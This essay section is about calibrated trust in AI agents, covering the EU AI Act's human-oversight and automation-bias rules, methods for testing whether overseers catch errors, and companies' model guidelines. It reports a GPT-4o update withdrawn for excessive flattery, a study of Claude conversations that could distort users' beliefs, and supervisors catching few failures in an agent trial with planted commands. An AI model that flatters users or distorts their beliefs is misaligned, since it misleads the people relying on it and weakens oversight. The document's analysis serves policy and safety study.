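Trust in an agent should follow how well it can be expected to perform in the conditions where someone will use it, and reliance should also depend on what a failure would cost. Measured performance is only evidence about the first of these. Let *q* be the chance of a serious failure in a session, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of such failures that a review would catch in time, and *c* the cost of the review. Reviewing is worthwhile if

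*r* × *q* × *L* > *c*

A user with 750 clean sessions can't rule out a failure risk of one in 250 per session. Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes and catches everything. If a failure would cause ten hours of work, reviewing saves her at most 2.4 minutes per session on average, so she should skip it. If a failure would destroy a customer database and cause 1,000 hours of work, reviewing could save up to four hours per session on average, so she should watch the agent closely despite the same record.

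A reviewer also has less reason to review if she misses most failures, although that gives her no more reason to trust the agent. If she catches only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did, the saving in the database example falls from four hours to about 33 minutes. If she catches 5%, as the testers did after 50 requests, it falls to 12 minutes, hardly more than the review takes.

One in 250 is a pessimistic figure, and the true risk may be far lower. It makes sense to use the pessimistic figure when the harm would be permanent, and a best guess when the agent's work is easy to undo. The calculation also goes wrong if the person doing it counts only her own losses, since a developer who skips the review saves ten minutes but puts her customers' data at risk.

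She can also reduce *L* instead of arguing about *q*. If a backup cuts the loss from 1,000 hours to ten, she can reasonably let the same agent, with the same record, work on the database without a review.

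## The EU AI Act and company rules on over-reliance

A recruiter who accepts a bad ranking from an AI system, or a benefits officer who accepts a mistaken fraud flag, seldom suffers for it. The applicant bears the loss, despite having no say in how much anyone trusted the system. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes some of the conditions for calibrated trust legal duties. AI companies have also written rules on how their models should treat people's trust, and these cover everyday chatbot use, which the Act's strictest duties mostly do not.

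### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The Act's duties on over-reliance apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, public benefits, credit scoring, student assessment and asylum decisions. A separate group covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the European Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

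An AI system can be high-risk under the Act even if a person signs off on its output. The European Commission's *Employment* guide classifies a tool that runs background checks on job applicants as high-risk because its flags heavily influence who advances, even though a person formally reviews each file. The companion *Essential Services* guide classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular benefits claim, but exempts one that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age. It also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for the case handler.

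The exemption for summaries depends on the case handler reviewing the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a case handler who trusts the summaries may stop opening the reports, and will then decide without whatever the summaries leave out. The exemption frees the tool from the Act's rule on automation bias, even though automation bias is what would make it dangerous. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for these classifications until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

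None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
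| Systems for public authorities that predate those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems that predate those dates | Only after a significant change in design |

Lawmakers attributed the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. The last row of the table could matter for a long time. If a company sells a hiring tool to private employers before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to the tool, even to copies sold later. The tool could still get worse, for instance because applicants start to write their CVs differently. Employers would then need new information about its accuracy, but the Act does not require anyone to provide it.

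Since February 2025, companies that make or use AI have also had a duty to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the July amendments weakened this duty from ensuring literacy to supporting its development. Under the new text, companies also need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too burdensome, especially for small firms. A separate article will still require proper training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

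### Information, awareness and authority

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measure used, and the circumstances that could change that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also report the system's performance for specific groups of people. Group figures are likely to be more useful to an overseer, since overall accuracy did little to help people tell right advice from wrong in the income experiment described earlier. But the instructions go to the deployer, and an overseer may not see them unless her employer passes them on.

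*Article 14* concerns the overseer herself. The provider must supply the system in such a way that she is able to:

- understand its capacities and limits and spot unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Awareness of automation bias helps least with a particular case, although it sounds closest to calibration. An overseer who knows that people tend to trust machines too much still doesn't know which of today's 200 recommendations to doubt. She also needs to understand the system and interpret its output, as the same article requires.

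For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each accepted 40% of wrong matches and 90% of right ones, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept 16% of wrong matches and 81% of right ones. But they look at the same photographs and know what the system suggested, so if one accepts a wrong match, the other is more likely to accept it too. The share of wrong matches that both accept would then be between 16% and 40%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate.

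Article 26 gives deployers their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, support and authority, which Ofqual's advisory group lacked. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it is used in decisions about them.

The Act's definition of a system's "intended purpose" also covers sales and promotional material, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. A company whose brochure promises that a tool can pick the best candidate unaided can't easily argue later that the manual described a modest aid to human judgement. In the US, by contrast, the dispute over the name "Autopilot" depended on California's law against misleading advertising.

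### What the maker of a hiring tool would have to do

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and recommends rejecting those at the bottom. To state the tool's accuracy, the company must decide what counts as a correct recommendation. Employers almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, just as Allegheny County never learned the outcome for families it didn't investigate. The company could ask experienced recruiters to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking, but this would build any prejudice they share into the definition of accuracy. It could also persuade employers to hire a few low-ranked applicants and follow their progress, which would give better evidence but take years. The instructions should explain which method the company used, since "90% accurate" could mean that the tool agrees with recruiters or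 that it predicts good work.

The company should then break the figure down by type of applicant. A tool that does well overall may do badly with people who have foreign degrees or long career breaks, and the Commission's guide warns that a ranking tool could exclude women or disabled candidates. A recruiter who knows where the tool is weak can read those applications closely and skim the rest.

The design of the screen matters too. Evidence from earlier sections suggests letting the recruiter read the application before she sees the recommendation, and making it quick for her to check facts the tool may have missed. Overruling the tool should take no more effort than agreeing with it. The Act requires suitable "human-machine interface tools" but does not prescribe any of this in detail.

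The employer mostly has to provide suitable people and enough time. A recruiter who has to confirm 500 rejections in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. She may be qualified and have full authority to overrule the tool, but still lack the time for the oversight that Article 14 describes.

A benefits agency would face many of the same problems, but it has the advantage that experts can often establish the right answer to a past claim, because eligibility depends on legal criteria. However, a case handler may overrule the system too late to prevent harm, for example by clearing a claim after a fraud flag has already suspended someone's payments for six weeks.

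### What would show that overseers catch errors

Employers need evidence that their oversight works, but what they have is often weak. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows only who is responsible. Training certificates are slightly better evidence, although training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice.

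Records of how often people overrule the system can't settle whether they rely on it too much, either. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and two teams of recruiters each overrule it 40 times. One team correctly overrules 35 of the 50 wrong rejections. The other picks 40 applicants at random and can expect to correct two. Both teams have an override rate of 4%, so an inspector who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart.

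For a better test, the employer could mix fictitious applications into the ordinary work, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and count how many right and wrong recommendations the recruiters overrule. No real applicant would lose a job because of the planted errors. These errors should be about as rare as real ones, and the test should run for weeks, because vigilance can fade, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's testers.

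Such a test has to be large. If recruiters catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their true success rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. If they catch 240 of 300, the range narrows to between 75% and 84%. But at one planted error in every 20 applications, 300 errors would take 6,000 applications, more than a small employer will receive in years. The provider could pool results from many customers, but it would then learn how well oversight works on average, not whether it works in one overstretched office.

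The test also needs recruiters who judge the same applications without the tool. Otherwise nobody can say whether the tool caused a mistake or the recruiter would have made it anyway.

### The law names a bias but sets no test for it

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe no earlier EU law had explicitly named a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had referred in an opinion to experiments on people's excessive confidence in AI, but the recitals of the final Act, which explain its purpose, do not include this point.

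Their main objection is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when that duty should fall on the deployer instead, or at least on both. Psychologists have traced the bias partly to the design of the system, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The deployer controls most of those. Article 26 narrows the gap by requiring deployers to use trained and supported overseers, but it doesn't mention the bias.

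Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they have told overseers that automation bias exists. They argue that courts and regulators should demand measures that make the bias less likely. The Act's text gives them some support, because it lists awareness as a means to the article's opening requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A notice that doesn't change how overseers behave would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

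A notice that does change behaviour could be worse if it makes recruiters doubt every recommendation from a tool that is usually right. Most of the recommendations they reject will then be correct, as in the earlier example of highlighted words. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers nevertheless have an incentive to encourage this overcorrection, since the Act names only over-reliance. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred to tolerate human errors as long as humans make the decisions. That is a defensible choice about who should decide, but applicants whom the tool rightly recommended could be rejected.

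Enforcement is also difficult, because a single decision can't establish that someone was biased, and in many cases nobody knows what the right decision was. Even good data may not settle an individual complaint. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 25% of strong applicants when they work alone, and 40% when the tool wrongly recommends rejection. The tool is then responsible for roughly 15 of every 40 such mistakes. An applicant could prove that the tool makes recruiters worse and still be unable to show that, more likely than not, the tool was the reason she was rejected. A regulator could easily act on the same figures, because it has to judge the system as a whole. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also says there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

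The usual reply is that a law should set the goal and leave the tests to standards and guidance, which experts can revise as the research improves. This is reasonable, since a threshold that suits hiring might be wrong for emergency calls. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply these articles, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. But the standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties.

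Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. They are wary of prescribing the same measures for every system. A standard could avoid that problem by letting companies choose their own screens and training, provided they tested them by a set method and published the results. Companies would plant errors, include a comparison group that works without the tool, and report separately how often people overruled right and wrong recommendations.

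Some critics would rely less on individual overseers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by Ben Green, a critic of human-oversight policies, to require institutions to justify and evaluate an AI system before adopting it and submit it to democratic review. The proposal would help most where overseers are unlikely to catch errors. It could not replace them entirely, because a system that passes review may still fail later, and someone has to notice the failure.

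### What companies ask of their own models

A company can shape its model's behaviour directly, which lawmakers can't, so its rules are mostly addressed to the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, quoted earlier, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance on itself for the sake of engagement. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and can reasonably leave the work to Claude. But if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account.

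However, a person might endorse her reliance on Claude after long reflection and still have poorly calibrated trust because she is wrong about how often it errs. Claude cannot easily detect this within a conversation. Only an experiment could show whether her trust would fall if the model got worse, because that depends on how she would behave in other circumstances.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is more specific about uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, a model should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The document also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

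The ranking doesn't say how sure a model must be before it drops its hedges, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the last. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.6, 0, −0.4 and −2. A model that is right with probability *p* should then answer confidently when

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0.6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 80%. Between 40% and 80% it should hedge, and below 40% it should decline to answer. If a confident mistake costs only 1 point instead of 2, the upper threshold falls to 60%. Two models could therefore follow the same ranking and sound very different, and a user who moved from one to the other would have to learn afresh what its confidence meant.

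The Model Spec also tells models not to change their stance on a factual question just to agree with the user. Such flattery is bad for calibration because the user may mistake it for a second opinion. If she thinks a contract is safe to sign and the model only repeats her view, she may feel more certain even though she has learned nothing. Researchers can test for this quite easily by asking a model the same question several times and stating a different opinion each time.

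A company can have a written rule against a behaviour without testing its models for it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its checks before release had included no specific evaluation of flattery. The small number of users in its trials had liked the model, but their approval was poor evidence that they could rely on it, and may have resulted from the flattery.

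Anthropic has some evidence of the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for it. The researchers judged this potential from the conversation text, so they did not measure whether anyone's trust was misplaced.

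Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements protect people's power to intervene, much as Article 14's right to override and stop a system does, but people use that power well only if they know when something has gone wrong. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to measure.

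These companies test their models' honesty and flattery, but none appears to have published an experiment that secretly makes a model worse and checks whether users trust it less. Anthropic's trial with planted commands came closest, but it measured how well people supervised an agent, not whether Anthropic's constitution had helped them.

### Should governments try to raise trust in AI?

Governments often treat low public trust in AI as an obstacle to its wider use. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission called a lack of trust a main factor holding back wider use of the technology. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of the law's purposes. A 2019 US executive order also included fostering public trust and confidence in AI as a goal.

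The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust the rest, rather than simply trust more. Misplaced trust is harmful. For example, the investors who put the most faith in the fraudster Bernard Madoff lost the most. To place trust well, people need evidence of whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill adds that polls offer little help because they measure general attitudes, not whether those attitudes are well placed. If a poll finds that trust in AI has risen from 40% to 60%, people may have learned which systems work, or advertising may have persuaded them.

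Her argument also applies to transparency. Publishing information doesn't help people place trust well if they can't understand or check it. Instructions under Article 13 could be complete and correct and still leave a job applicant with no idea whether to accept the tool's assessment of her.

Those who want to raise trust can reply that distrust also does harm. In the randomised trial described earlier, the child-welfare score kept some children out of hospital. A county that rejected a similar tool because its residents disliked algorithms would lose that benefit, and the children who went to hospital as a result would not know that the tool could have helped them.

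O'Neill could accept all of this, since distrust of something trustworthy is misplaced too. The disagreement is about what to do when people can't judge for themselves. People can't investigate every system that affects them, just as they can't test their own medicines, so most have to trust whoever does the checking. A government could reasonably encourage that trust, provided the checks separate good systems from bad. The Act's CE marking is meant for this purpose, and a provider uses it to indicate that its system meets the requirements. If providers can earn the mark by warning overseers about automation bias, without showing that the overseers catch errors, it will lead people to rely on good and bad systems alike, like the lenient test in the vendor example. Hiring tools don't have to meet the requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so the Act gives applicants no reason yet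 to trust one.
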